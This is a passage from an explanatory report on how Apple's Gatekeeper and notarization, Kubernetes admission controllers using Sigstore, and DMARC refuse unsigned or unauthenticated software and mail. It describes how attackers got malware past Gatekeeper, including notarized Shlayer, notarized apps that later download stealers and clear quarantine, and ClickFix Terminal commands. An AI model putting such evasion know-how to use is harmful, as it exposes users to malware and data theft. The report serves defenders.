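For years, though, users could easily get round the refusal. Double-clicking an unnotarized program brought up a message with no button for opening it, but users could still Control-click its icon, choose Open and confirm. Makers of adware, which forces advertising on users, began putting these instructions on the background of the disk image that held their program. Malwarebytes' *Apple's notarization process fails to protect* (2020) reports that many people followed them.

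Apple removed the Control-click route in macOS Sequoia in 2024. The user now has to try to open the program, go to the Privacy & Security page of System Settings, click "Open Anyway", confirm, and enter a password. The button disappears after about an hour. Several developers and writers quoted in *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (2024) thought this excessive. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, asked where the attacks were that would justify the change. Apple gives a partial answer in *Open an app by overriding security settings*, where it says that overriding these settings is the most common way for a Mac to get infected with malware, but it doesn't give a figure.

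The notarization requirement seems to have changed little since. The Eclectic Light Company's *What's happening with code signing and future macOS?* (2026) reported in January 2026 that Apple had given no warning of changes to notarization for macOS 27 or later. Apple's newer measures, in macOS 26 and 27, deal with attacks that Gatekeeper fails to stop or never checks.

### Quarantine and the remaining overrides

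Gatekeeper checks applications, plug-ins and installer packages from outside the App Store, but whether it refuses them depends on the quarantine attribute. If an unnotarized application doesn't have the attribute, Gatekeeper still looks for a ticket but lets the application run, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Gatekeeper and notarization in Sequoia* explains. Developers need this to run programs they have just built. But any running program can download a second one and delete its quarantine attribute, and Gatekeeper will not refuse the second program.

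Macs with Apple's own processors are stricter in requiring all code to be signed, but an "ad hoc" signature is enough. Anyone can make one on their own machine without a certificate, so it identifies the file but not its author.

Oakley tested the remaining overrides on macOS 26.6.1, in The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you run code that hasn't been notarised?* (2026). He altered three of his own apps so that one had a broken signature, one had none, and one had only an ad hoc signature. He then tried each with and without the quarantine attribute, on fresh virtual Macs with different settings. The apps with a broken or missing signature never ran. The results for the ad hoc app depended on the settings:

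| Setting | With quarantine attribute | Without quarantine attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Refused | Opened without a warning |
| Apps allowed from "Anywhere" | Opened after a warning | Opened without a warning |
| App listed as a developer tool | Refused | Opened without a warning |

To get the "Anywhere" setting, an owner must run a command with administrator rights and then choose the option in System Settings. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* states that an owner can disable Gatekeeper completely, but Oakley's log showed that macOS still ran Gatekeeper's checks and scanned the app for malware with "Anywhere" chosen. The setting's only effect was to let him open the app after macOS had found that its ticket was missing.

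An organization that manages its employees' Macs can forbid overrides. Employees then need the organization's approval to run an unnotarized app, and Gatekeeper's refusal is about as firm as a driver refusal on a Windows machine in enforcement mode.

### Notarized adware in August 2020

In August 2020 Peter Dantini, a Twitter user, noticed that homebrew.sh, a website with an address like that of a popular developer tool, was pushing a fake Adobe Flash Player update. He told the security researcher Patrick Wardle, who found that Apple had notarized the installers. They contained Shlayer, which installs adware and was then probably the most common malware on Macs. Wardle wrote on his site, Objective-See, that as far as he knew this was the first malicious code to be notarized.

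Shlayer's makers may not have had to change much to get it notarized. Malwarebytes compared a notarized copy with an older one and found only minor differences in the parts of the code it examined. It concluded that either Apple's scan couldn't detect Shlayer at all, although the malware had been around for a couple of years, or a small change had been enough to evade the scan.

Apple revoked its approval of the installers on Friday 28 August, after Wardle reported them. By Sunday the same site was offering new installers, which Apple had also notarized. Their signatures named a different developer and were dated early Friday afternoon, Hawaii time, probably after Apple had revoked the first batch. The notarization scan takes minutes, so an attacker with a spare developer account can replace a revoked program the same day.

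Apple explains in *Notarization* that it can now revoke a single program by sending Macs a "revocation ticket" containing the program's hash. Gatekeeper checks these tickets when a program starts, and a revocation ticket overrides the approval stapled to the program. Apple sends out revocation tickets much more often than it can update XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS. A Mac that has received the ticket can block the program even offline. Windows, by contrast, ignores certificate revocation lists when it loads a driver. Apple can revoke a program only after learning that it is malicious.

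### Approved programs that fetch malware later

Johnson predicted a harder problem in 2019. He pointed out that malware authors don't need to send Apple their malware. They could notarize an innocent app and later change a setting on their own server to make the app download something harmful. The app would then delete the quarantine attribute from the download.

In December 2025 Jamf, which sells management and security software for Macs, described an attack much like this in *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025). It reported finding a notarized program that posed as the installer for a messaging app. After checking for an internet connection, the program downloaded a script from the attackers' server, removed the script's quarantine attribute and ran it. The script was MacSync Stealer, which steals passwords and other private data. Some of the samples on VirusTotal had been flagged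 by just one antivirus engine, and Apple had not revoked any of the program's hashes when Jamf checked. Apple revoked the developer's certificate after Jamf reported it.

Jamf found a more elaborate version in July 2026. Xhaflaire (2026), in *CrashStealer*, describes a notarized program called Werkbit, which came with a stapled ticket and so passed Gatekeeper at first launch. It then worked through these steps:

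1. Werkbit fetched a file from GitHub, a respectable site that developers use to share code. The file contained a command.
2. The command downloaded a script from the attackers' own server.
3. The script downloaded the real malware, disguised as Apple's crash-reporting tool, and put it in a hidden folder.
4. The script cleared the malware's quarantine attribute, replaced its signature with an ad hoc one made on the victim's Mac, and started it.

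The malware prompted the victim for their password, tested it, and used it to unlock the keychain, where macOS stores other passwords. It also searched for about 80 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and 14 password managers. The attackers' website gave the installer only to visitors with a meeting PIN, which probably made it harder for researchers to get a copy.

Revocation by hash works poorly against the second program in such a chain. CrashStealer copies itself so that it can restart whenever the victim logs in, and it re-signs the copy. This changes the CDHash even though the code is the same, so blocking one victim's copy may not block another's. Apple can revoke Werkbit to protect people who haven't opened it yet, but this doesn't remove CrashStealer from a Mac that already has it.

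Apple's scan at upload could not have found CrashStealer in Werkbit because Werkbit did not contain it. The scan could in principle have detected that Werkbit downloads and runs code, but any legitimate app that updates itself does the same. Microsoft's signing programme approved malicious loaders that worked in a similar way.

Notarizing an app may reduce later checks on it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* summarises an October 2025 investigation which found that macOS 26 skips XProtect's malware scan for quarantined apps that are notarized. In Oakley's 2026 test, XProtect did scan the app that had no notarization ticket. If both findings are typical, an attacker who gets malware notarized also avoids the scan on the victim's Mac.

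In August 2026 Apple added rules to XProtect that deal with what a program does after it starts. In the Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), Oakley explains that the rules will stop unauthorized apps from opening certain folders, such as those where browsers keep their data. A notarization ticket isn't enough to gain access. The rules name particular developers and apps, starting with eight apps, which Oakley takes as an implicit admission that notarization has limits. He expected the protection to work only on macOS 27, which doesn't run on Intel Macs.

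### Commands that victims type themselves

Other attackers avoid Gatekeeper by persuading the victim to run a command. In a "ClickFix" attack, a web page claims that something is broken, or that visitors must prove they are human, and gives instructions. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* explains that the victim copies and runs a command, which downloads malware without the usual browser checks. On a Mac, the victim pastes the command into Terminal, the application for typing commands. The tools that run it are part of macOS, and a file downloaded this way need not have a quarantine attribute, so the attack can proceed without Gatekeeper blocking it.

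Snell, who spoke to members of Apple's security team in 2026, says the earlier refusals led scammers to use Terminal. Notarization made malware harder to install, so scammers talked victims through overriding Gatekeeper. Apple then made the override so tedious that most scammers switched to Terminal.

Apple responded in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, by checking what people paste into Terminal. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, a warning appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a suspicious command copied from a website, a chat or an email. The user can click "Paste Anyway" unless macOS detects known malware in the command, in which case it blocks the paste. Snell adds that macOS is more lenient if it finds developers' tools on the machine, since the owner is more likely to understand the command.

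Some attackers have instead moved away from Terminal. Earlier versions of MacSync relied on victims pasting commands or dragging files into Terminal, but its makers had adopted a notarized program by December 2025, three months before the new warning arrived. Attackers seem to use whichever route is easiest at the time, and that is evidently sometimes a notarized program.

### The charge of security theatre

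Johnson calls the malware scan "security theater", meaning that it looks protective but stops few serious attackers. But honest developers have to upload every release and wait for Apple. On one day in April 2019, the notary service had two 90-minute outages. Johnson also objects to the entry requirements, and argued in a later post that Apple should give every Mac developer a free signing certificate on lenient terms, because some honest developers can't or won't join its programme due to the cost or the contract.

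Oakley replied in The Eclectic Light Company's *There's more to notarization than that* (2019) that Johnson had taken too narrow a view. He was most concerned about attackers who replace a popular app on its own website with a malicious copy, as happened with the video converter HandBrake. Before notarization, an attacker could sign the copy with a developer certificate bought cheaply on the black market. Oakley expected Apple to compare each submission with the developer's previous ones and become suspicious if, for example, an unknown person in another country submitted a new version. Clement's experience undermined one part of his case, the assumption that a thief would need access to the real developer's account. But Apple does compare submissions. It says in *Q&A with the Mac notary service team* (2024) that it builds a profile of each developer's software to help distinguish it from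 malware and from other developers' apps.

Oakley's stronger argument, in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why notarize apps?*, is that notarization lets Apple investigate and block malware sooner once someone discovers it, because Apple already has the program and its hashes. When Apple relied on certificates alone, it first had to find a copy of the malware, which by then could have been running on users' Macs for a long time. Johnson doubts that certificates were as imprecise as people claim, and calls it a myth that revoking one had to disable everything the developer had ever signed.

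The known cases support Oakley only in part. Apple acted within days in 2020, and it revoked the MacSync developer's certificate. But in both cases it acted after outside researchers had reported the malware, though it had held copies from the start. A stored copy speeds up the response to a report, but doesn't help much if nobody recognises the program as malicious. Oakley also wrote that fast blocking and the need to disguise malware had been enough to deter attackers from abusing notarization. MacSync and CrashStealer make that claim hard to defend, and by April 2026 Oakley was describing fraudulent apps on his own blog as "commonly notarised".

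Notarization helps Apple trace malware to a developer account, and closing the account costs the attacker money. But Malwarebytes put the price of a certificate at $99, which is small compared with what a thief can take from one cryptocurrency wallet. The name on the account may also be false or belong to someone else. Shlayer's makers used at least three names in a few days.

Johnson softened his view at the end of 2025. In a post quoted in *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025), he suggested that Apple may have designed notarization with XcodeGhost in mind. In that 2015 attack, developers unknowingly distributed apps containing malware. An upload scan could stop such developers, who have no reason to disguise the malware. Johnson still doubted that this benefit justified the drawbacks, and he complained that Apple had never publicly explained the purpose of notarization.

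Apple publishes no statistics on notarization, although it could settle much of the argument with data it has or could collect. The number of uploads it rejects as malware would show whether the scan catches anything, though not how many attackers it deters. To test Oakley's claim about speed, Apple could report how long each malicious app kept its ticket and how many Macs opened it in that time. Outsiders could then compare those figures with the ones for malware from before 2019 that had only a certificate. Apple says it doesn't link Gatekeeper's checks to individual users, but it could count the checks without identifying anyone.

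The most useful figures would show how many infections begin with a notarized program, an override, a pasted command or something else. Sequoia provides a natural comparison, because some people updated in 2024 and others stayed on the previous version, where Control-click still worked. If total infections fell among those who updated, after allowing for differences between the two groups, the stricter refusal protected people. It only shifted attackers to another method if infections through overrides fell but pasted commands made up the difference. Apple's statement that overriding is the most common route suggests that Apple has at least a rough breakdown. But the statement is undated and hard to reconcile with Snell's account that most scammers have already given up on overrides.

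## Kubernetes admission controllers that enforce Sigstore policies

On Windows and the Mac, the manufacturer writes the rule for which software may run, and the owner's computer enforces it. Kubernetes, which runs server software packaged as container images, comes with no such rule. It will download and run any image it is pointed to, no matter who built it, as the payments company Block explains in *Kube-Policies BinauthZ*. An organisation that wants its servers to refuse unsigned images has to install the check, write the policy and decide on the exceptions itself.

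### Containers, clusters and the admission step

A container image packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so the program runs the same way on any server. Organisations store images in an online registry such as Docker Hub. A running copy of an image is a container, and Kubernetes runs containers on a group of servers called a cluster. In a survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation that looks after Kubernetes, 82% of container users said they ran Kubernetes in production.

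Kubernetes runs containers on servers called nodes, and a control plane decides what each node runs. The basic unit in Kubernetes is the pod, which is one or more containers that run together. People usually create a Deployment rather than creating pods by hand. The Deployment specifies how many copies of a pod to keep running, such as five, and Kubernetes creates the pods and replaces any that crash. Administrators can divide a cluster into namespaces, often one for each team or application.

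Every request to create a pod goes to the control plane, which first checks who sent it and whether the sender has permission. It then passes the request to the admission controllers, programs that can change or reject it. If a controller rejects the request, no node receives it and the pod's image doesn't run.

Many organisations also check images in the automated pipeline that builds and deploys them. But an engineer who changes an image by hand to fix an outage bypasses the pipeline, and Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* recommends admission control for this reason. Its claim that no route to deployment skips admission is slightly too strong, because someone with administrator access to a node can put a pod definition directly on its disk, and the node will run that pod without an admission controller's approval.

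### How Sigstore signs an image

Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. When Ana signed her photo-renaming program, she had to keep a private key secret for as long as anyone trusted it, and many developers are bad at this. Sigstore instead uses a new key for each signature and ties it to an identity that the developer already has, such as an email account or an automated build job. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, describe the usual parts of such a system. If Ana's company builds her program as an image, they work together like this:

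1. Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, generates a new pair of keys on the build server.
2. The build service issues a token that states which job is running.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the job and soon expires.
4. Cosign signs the image's hash and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns proof of the entry.
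5. Cosign stores the signature in the registry beside the image, along with the certificate and the proof. Nobody needs the private key again.

The certificate will usually have expired by the time a cluster runs the image, so the checker has to know that Cosign signed while it was still valid. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) sets out this condition for a similar design:

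t_start ≤ t_log ≤ t_end

Here t_start and t_end are the beginning and end of the certificate's life, and t_log is the time the log recorded the signature. The log supplies t_log, so a signer can't backdate a signature as attackers did with Windows drivers. The design depends on enough outsiders watching the log to catch an operator who rewrites it.

Sigstore aims to keep its public log available 99.5% of the time, which allows for almost two days of outages a year. An outage can stop people from signing new images, but it needn't stop a cluster from admitting images that are already signed, because the proof is already in the registry.

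### One image under two policies

Suppose a colleague of Ana's asks the cluster to run "photo-renamer:latest". Here "latest" is a tag, a label that the publisher can move to a different image at any time. If a controller checked the image by its tag, the node might download a different image a minute later. The cluster therefore needs the image's digest, a hash that identifies one exact image.

Sigstore makes an admission controller called policy-controller. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, it looks up the tag and fixes the request to the digest, so that the node runs the same image that the controller checked. It then finds every policy whose pattern matches the image, fetches the signatures from the registry, and checks them against each policy. Two policies might treat Ana's image like this:

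| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Everything in the company's registry | Everything in the company's registry |
| Who must vouch for the signer | The company's build service | The company's build service |
| Required signer | The release job for photo-renamer | The release job for the payroll system |
| Result for Ana's image | Admitted | Refused |

The signature is valid in both cases, but the second policy requires a different signer. A policy that accepted any signer would provide almost no protection, because anyone with a Google or GitHub account can get a Sigstore certificate.

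Kubernetes' *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes* demonstrates the same thing with a real image, although there the software on the node checks the signature. The node accepted the image when the policy named the signer's email address. When the policy named a different address, the node refused the image, and the error message gave both the expected address and the one found. An unsigned image failed with the message "A signature was required, but no signature exists".

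An image covered by several policies must satisfy all of them. A single policy can list several acceptable signers, any one of which is enough, so adding a signer to an existing policy loosens the rule, while adding another policy tightens it.

A policy can also require an attestation, which is a signed statement of facts about the image, such as which source code and build system produced it. (This is unrelated to remote attestation or Microsoft's attestation signing.) The administrator should specify what the statement must contain, because otherwise policy-controller checks only that one exists. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Policy-Controller package* describes a 2022 flaw in early versions that let in an image with no attestation of the required type if it had a validly signed one of another type.

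### Settings that decide whether the cluster refuses

By default, policy-controller checks only the namespaces that an administrator has labelled for checking, so installing it does not by itself make a cluster refuse anything. The administrator can instead have it check every namespace except the labelled ones, but Sigstore warns that this might "cause some grief in system namespaces", where Kubernetes runs its own components. Either way, anyone with permission to edit a namespace's labels can switch off the check there.

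In the namespaces it covers, policy-controller refuses images that match no policy by default, but an administrator can configure it to allow them, with or without a warning. Sigstore suggests the warning for organisations that are still introducing the check. The warning setting works as an audit mode, and the software doesn't force anyone to end it.

Administrators can also write a policy that passes certain images without checking for a signature. This is meant for unsigned software, such as helper containers from another supplier. The pattern can cover one image or a whole registry. Sigstore describes a policy that passes every image, which administrators can combine with stricter policies for selected images. This is a reasonable way to begin, but until someone extends the stricter policies, an attacker can avoid them by using an image they don't cover.

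Kubernetes lets the administrator choose what happens when the controller crashes or takes too long to respond. If the check fails open, anyone who can overload the controller can get an unsigned image in. If it fails closed, running pods carry on, but Kubernetes can't replace those that crash or add more when traffic rises, so a short fault in the controller can grow into an outage of the company's own service. The risk is worst if the rule also covers the controller's own pods, because the cluster might then be unable to restart the controller without the controller's approval.

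Withdrawing trust is slow because an admission controller examines requests, and a pod that is already running makes none. If a company learns that someone has stolen a signing identity and removes that identity from the policy, the cluster will refuse new pods that depend on it, but the old ones will keep running until somebody stops them.

### Kyverno, Google's service and GitHub's fork

Kyverno, the main open-source alternative, is a general policy engine. It can check signatures and also refuse, for example, containers that request too much access to the node. Its dedicated policy type for images became stable in version 1.17, released on 2 February 2026, whereas Sigstore still describes policy-controller as under active development. Kyverno can likewise refuse images or only report them, and administrators can grant exceptions.

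Google Cloud's equivalent, Binary Authorization, runs as a service for the clusters that Google hosts, so the customer doesn't have to keep a controller running. The customer still writes the policy and can start with a trial mode that only records violations. In an emergency, a user can add a "break-glass" label that lets a pod bypass the check and leaves an entry in the audit log. Google chose to have the service fail open, so a cluster that can't reach it admits the image. This protects customers from an outage at Google, but the check can lapse when they don't expect it.

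GitHub took a third approach and built on Sigstore's controller. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) announced a way for clusters to refuse images without a GitHub build attestation, using a modified copy, or fork, of policy-controller. GitHub archived the fork and stopped supporting it on 23 September 2025. It had always called the fork temporary and had promised to archive it once Sigstore's version included the missing features. A change by jkylekelly (2025), merged the same day, moved users to Sigstore's version. In June 2025, GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) had also announced a second route through OPA Gatekeeper, an admission controller unrelated to Apple's Gatekeeper.

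The move exposed a gap in verification, since a cluster can require a GitHub attestation without requiring public logging of the certificate behind it. GitHub's policy must now explicitly turn off policy-controller's requirement for a receipt showing that the signer's certificate is in a public log, using a setting whose name begins with "insecure". The fork skipped that requirement automatically.

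According to GitHub's current instructions, the policy does nothing until someone chooses the namespaces it applies to. It then refuses any image that matches no pattern, though administrators can list images to exempt.

### Block's deployment

According to Block's account, its engineers added signature checking to an admission controller that already enforced other security rules. They didn't want a second controller, because a controller failure can stop a whole cluster, and they didn't want to pay a vendor for every node.

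Block uses Sigstore's tools, but signs images with keys held in Amazon's key management service instead of using Sigstore's short-lived certificates. Each rule pairs a section of the image registry with the key that must have signed the images there. Block does not mention a transparency log. Without one, it would have to detect misuse of a key from its own records or Amazon's.

The controller checks pods. Sigstore's controller also checks Deployments by default, so that users learn of a refusal immediately and aren't left with an accepted Deployment whose pods never start. Block preferred to check only pods, the unit that runs, because many kinds of Kubernetes object can contain an image address, and code to search each of them would keep falling out of date.

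Checking images quickly was difficult because one Deployment can create many pods within seconds, and each check requires calls to the registry and the key service. Block allows ten seconds for all the images in a request. The controller checks them in parallel and caches each result for up to an hour. If it can't finish in time, it rejects the request.

If an image is unsigned, has the wrong signature or comes from an unknown registry, the controller rejects it and caches the refusal, since another attempt would fail too. If the registry is overloaded or the key service is down, the controller also rejects the image but doesn't cache the result, so that a retry can succeed. Caching probably slows revocation a little, because an image that passed just before Block withdrew a key could presumably pass again until the cached result expired.

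Block also reads the signed details attached to each image, such as the source code version, branch and build system. Its policies can then require that an approved system built the image, or that the code came from a branch where two people had to approve every change. Block tests every change to the controller by checking that the cluster admits a properly signed image and refuses an unsigned one, one signed with another build system's key, and one signed with the right key but listing the wrong build system.

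The policy doesn't check images that have an exception or come from approved repositories. In system namespaces the check fails open, and operators get an alert when this happens. Block doesn't say how many images it has refused or exempted, so outsiders can't judge how much of its software goes through the check.

Block's reasons were partly regulatory. As a listed company that handles payments, it must satisfy the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting, and PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. It presents the admission check as a way to continuously enforce its rules on software changes and leave evidence for auditors. Datadog's *Secure Your Container Images With Signature Verification* describes a similar system intended instead to limit the damage if an attacker breaks into the company's image registry or the control plane.

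### How many images are signed, and who checks

Signatures are much easier to count than verifications. Sigstore's *Client statistics* (2025) reports that its logs grow by about 20 million entries a week, mostly from a few automated tools. These entries cover all kinds of software, not only container images. Sigstore also publishes a searchable copy of the log for researchers. But a verifier can do nearly all its work offline, so Sigstore cannot know how many organisations verify signatures.

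Docker has published one of the few measurements of how often downloads are verified, though it covers an older scheme called Docker Content Trust. Users had to turn the scheme on, and Docker (2025) found that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub used it. It is due to shut down completely on 8 December 2026. Docker (2026) says the quickest fix for users who just need their downloads to keep working is to turn verification off, but it recommends moving to Cosign or a rival called Notation.

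*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often publishers sign their software. In 2023 they had signed 1.0% of the tagged images on Docker Hub, again under the older scheme. On Maven Central, a registry for Java software that requires signatures, the figure was 97.1%. The researchers found no jump in signing after well-known attacks, such as the 2020 SolarWinds breach, or after new government standards. Publishers changed their behaviour because of the registry's policy, much as certificate authorities began logging certificates only when Chrome was about to refuse unlogged ones.

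Still, requiring publishers to sign does not ensure that they sign properly. Only 72.9% of the 2023 signatures on Maven Central passed the researchers' checks, and nearly all the failures involved the public key, which had often expired or could not be found. Some of the expired keys were probably valid when the publisher signed. But among packages whose keys eventually expired, publishers had signed about one in six after the expiry date. Publishers would probably have fixed more of these signatures if users had been refusing them.

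Surveys give higher figures for containers. Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026) found that 49% of 600 IT professionals said their organisations used image signing and verification. In DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026), 12% of 222 respondents said they always signed images before deploying them to production, and another 32% sometimes did. Both companies sell products in this area. Neither figure measures how many clusters refuse unsigned images, and Red Hat's 49% could include organisations that check only some namespaces or only log failures.

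Part of the explanation is that signing tools are difficult to use. Kalu and colleagues studied about 3,900 problem reports and other discussions on GitHub about Sigstore and four other signing systems, from November 2021 to November 2025. Many of the complaints were about command-line tools, writing policies and verifying signatures. The researchers conclude that these systems free developers from managing keys but shift the difficulty to configuration and verification. Complaints about several of the projects fell over time, which may mean the tools improved, but the number of complaints also depends on how many people use a tool and report its faults. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore, also found persistent irritations, alongside strong adoption.

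A 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, described verification as "often afterthought". According to the slides, people want a single "verified" switch, but someone must first decide which signers count, whether tags may change, and whether the checker may use the network or reuse old results. Only the organisation can answer most of these questions, so a software supplier can't turn the check on for everyone.

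When checking is left to whoever installs the software, it may not happen. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested this with AI assistants that installed research software. In 2,114 trials, no assistant verified a signature or an attestation. Even when a valid signature was available for a release, the assistants downloaded the signature or its key in only 2 of 192 trials. These were not cluster deployments, but they suggest that an organisation shouldn't rely on the person or program installing the software to run the check, which an admission controller runs regardless of what the installer does.

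### Stolen identities

In spring 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of two security scanners, Trivy and KICS, on Docker Hub. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that nobody broke into Docker's systems and that the images went through the normal publishing process.

An admission policy can help against this kind of attack if the attacker has stolen only a password for the registry. The password lets the attacker upload an image but not sign it as the publisher's build job, so a cluster that requires that signature would refuse the image. If the attacker controls the build job, Sigstore will issue a genuine certificate and the image will pass.

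In the second case the log at least gives the publisher a chance to notice. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a program that monitors Rekor and alerts publishers to signatures made in their name. As with Ana's stolen key, the alert may come too late. A cluster's operator could reduce the risk by approving only digests that its own staff have reviewed, though every update would then take more work.

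### A rule the organisation sets for itself

The organisation that runs a Kubernetes cluster writes the admission rule it has to follow. It chooses the signers, labels the namespaces, grants the exceptions and can uninstall the controller. A mistaken refusal takes down its own service, so it has a reason to loosen the rule whenever the check causes trouble. By contrast, Chrome refuses an unlogged certificate whatever the website's owner prefers, and Microsoft's driver policy applies even to a machine's administrator.

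For most companies this is not a flaw. They install the check to keep out attackers and catch their own employees' mistakes, and they don't want to run a malicious image. The check is much less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to be sure that the company itself isn't running something it shouldn't.

Defenders of self-imposed checks can reply that an organisation can divide control among several people. It can give the security team sole control of the policies and namespace labels, so that the engineers who deploy software can't change them. It can also require a second person to approve every policy change. Kubernetes can keep an audit log of these changes and of pods that the controllers refused. The check itself can support this division of control, as Block's policies do by admitting only code that two people have approved.

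These measures constrain individual engineers, who would either need a colleague's help to run an unapproved image or leave a record of doing so. But someone has to be able to repair a broken controller quickly, and that person can usually bypass it too. The audit log is only useful if it is stored where that person can't edit it. The measures also don't constrain the managers to whom both the security team and the engineers report, since those managers can approve an exception through the normal process.

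Outside auditors add some pressure, since a company like Block can face consequences if its records show unexplained exceptions. But auditors usually arrive after the image has run, and they mostly see the clusters the company shows them. A cluster where the company never installed the controller will have no refusals or exceptions for them to find.

Signature checks can also be moved out of the control plane's reach. In an ordinary cluster, nodes run what the control plane assigns them, so an attacker who takes over the admission controller can turn off the checks across the cluster. Kubernetes describes one remedy, in which software on each node checks signatures before downloading an image. That design had a gap, because a node doesn't download an image that is already on its disk. If a namespace with loose rules brought in an image, a stricter namespace on the same node would then run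 it without a signature check.

*C8s* (2026) goes further by having each node compare every container with a signed list of approved digests just before starting it. A service separate from the control plane signs the list, so someone who controls only the control plane can't add an image to it. Whoever controls the signing service can, so an organisation that controls both can still exempt itself. It would lose that power only if a second organisation held the signing key, but that organisation could then stop the first one's software from starting, on purpose or by mistake.

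## DMARC and the rejection of unauthenticated email

Anyone can write a false sender address on an email, and mail providers refuse some of these forgeries. The owner of a domain such as yahoo.com can use the DMARC standard (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) to publish a request that other providers refuse mail that falsely claims to come from it. Large providers such as Gmail also set their own requirements for people who send mail to their users.

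In both cases the relying party is the recipient's mail provider, which checks a message when another server tries to deliver it. A company whose Kubernetes cluster refuses a legitimate image disrupts its own service, but when a mail provider refuses a legitimate message, much of the harm falls on the sender, the recipient or the operator of a mailing list in between. People have argued about that harm since 2014.

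### SPF, DKIM and alignment

The basic email protocol does not check who sent a message. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate et al., 2023) compares its design to paper mail, with one set of addresses on the envelope and another on the letter inside. Servers return undeliverable mail to the envelope's sender address, but the recipient sees only the From address inside. The two can differ, and a dishonest sender can put any address in either place.

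Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail and publishes the list in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the message's envelope and checks whether the connecting server is on it.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the text of the message and some of its headers, including the From line, and names the domain responsible for it. The receiver gets that domain's public key from the DNS and checks the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the signed parts.

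Neither check stops a fraudster from using Ana's address. He can register a domain of his own, list his server, sign with his own key, and still put Ana's address in the From line. Both checks pass, but for his domain. DMARC therefore also requires alignment, which means that the domain that passed must match the one in the From line:

DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain aligns) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns)

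The domain owner chooses how close the match must be. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (RFC 9989; Herr and Levine, 2026), gives the example of a message with news.example.com in the From line. "Relaxed" alignment accepts a pass for foo.example.com because both names belong to example.com, while "strict" alignment requires the names to be identical. Nearly all owners use relaxed alignment.

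The owner also publishes one of three policies for messages that fail:

- "None" expresses no preference.
- "Quarantine" means that the owner considers the message suspicious. Providers usually put it in the spam folder.
- "Reject" means that the owner considers the failure a clear sign that the message is not a valid use of the domain.

Providers can send the owner regular reports on the mail that used its domain. These reports let the owner use "none" as an audit mode, to find legitimate services that fail the checks before asking providers to refuse their mail. The reports also reveal forgeries, somewhat as a certificate log reveals false certificates. But they go only to the owner and whoever the owner appoints, and providers don't have to send them.

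If a DNS failure prevents the check, the message neither passes nor fails, and the standard leaves the decision to the receiver. Unlike a computer loading a driver, the receiver can return a temporary error, and the sending server will normally try again later, so the receiver doesn't have to choose immediately between failing open and failing closed.

### One message, sent directly and through a mailing list

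Suppose Ana owns phototools.example and has published a "reject" policy. She emails Ben about a new version of her program. Her server is on her SPF list and signs the message with her DKIM key, so both checks pass for phototools.example. That domain matches the one in the From line, and Ben's provider accepts the message.

She then sends the same announcement to a photography mailing list that Ben reads:

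1. The list's server adds "[Photography]" to the subject and a footer with instructions for unsubscribing. Ana's DKIM signature no longer matches the text.
2. The server sends a copy to each subscriber, with the list's own address on the envelope so that it hears about failed deliveries. SPF now passes for lists.example.
3. Ben's provider sees Ana's address in the From line but finds no valid signature from her domain and no SPF pass for it. The message fails DMARC.
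4. The provider follows Ana's "reject" policy and refuses the message.
5. The list's software takes the refusal as a sign that Ben's address has stopped working, and may unsubscribe him.

| | Sent directly | Sent through the list |
|---|---|---|
| From address | ana@phototools.example | ana@phototools.example |
| Envelope domain | phototools.example | lists.example |
| SPF | Passes, aligned | Passes, not aligned |
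| Ana's DKIM signature | Valid, aligned | Broken |
| DMARC result | Pass | Fail |

The list could add its own DKIM signature, but that signature would be for lists.example and wouldn't align either. Ana's announcement therefore fails DMARC, just as a forgery would.

Simple forwarding causes less trouble. If Ben had given Ana an alumni address that forwards mail to his real mailbox, SPF would probably fail because the university's server isn't on Ana's list. Her DKIM signature would usually remain valid because the university doesn't alter the text. This is why Herr and Levine require domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail rather than rely on SPF alone.

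### Yahoo's switch to "reject" in 2014

Large companies, including Yahoo, Google, Facebook and PayPal, started DMARC in 2012. It suited companies that send mail straight to their customers, such as banks. But millions of people used Yahoo addresses for ordinary correspondence, including on mailing lists.

In spring 2014, criminals were sending phishing messages to millions of people in the names of acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. The messages were convincing because the criminals had secretly collected data on who knew whom, according to *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (DMARC.org, 2015). In early April, Yahoo responded by publishing a DMARC "reject" policy for yahoo.com.

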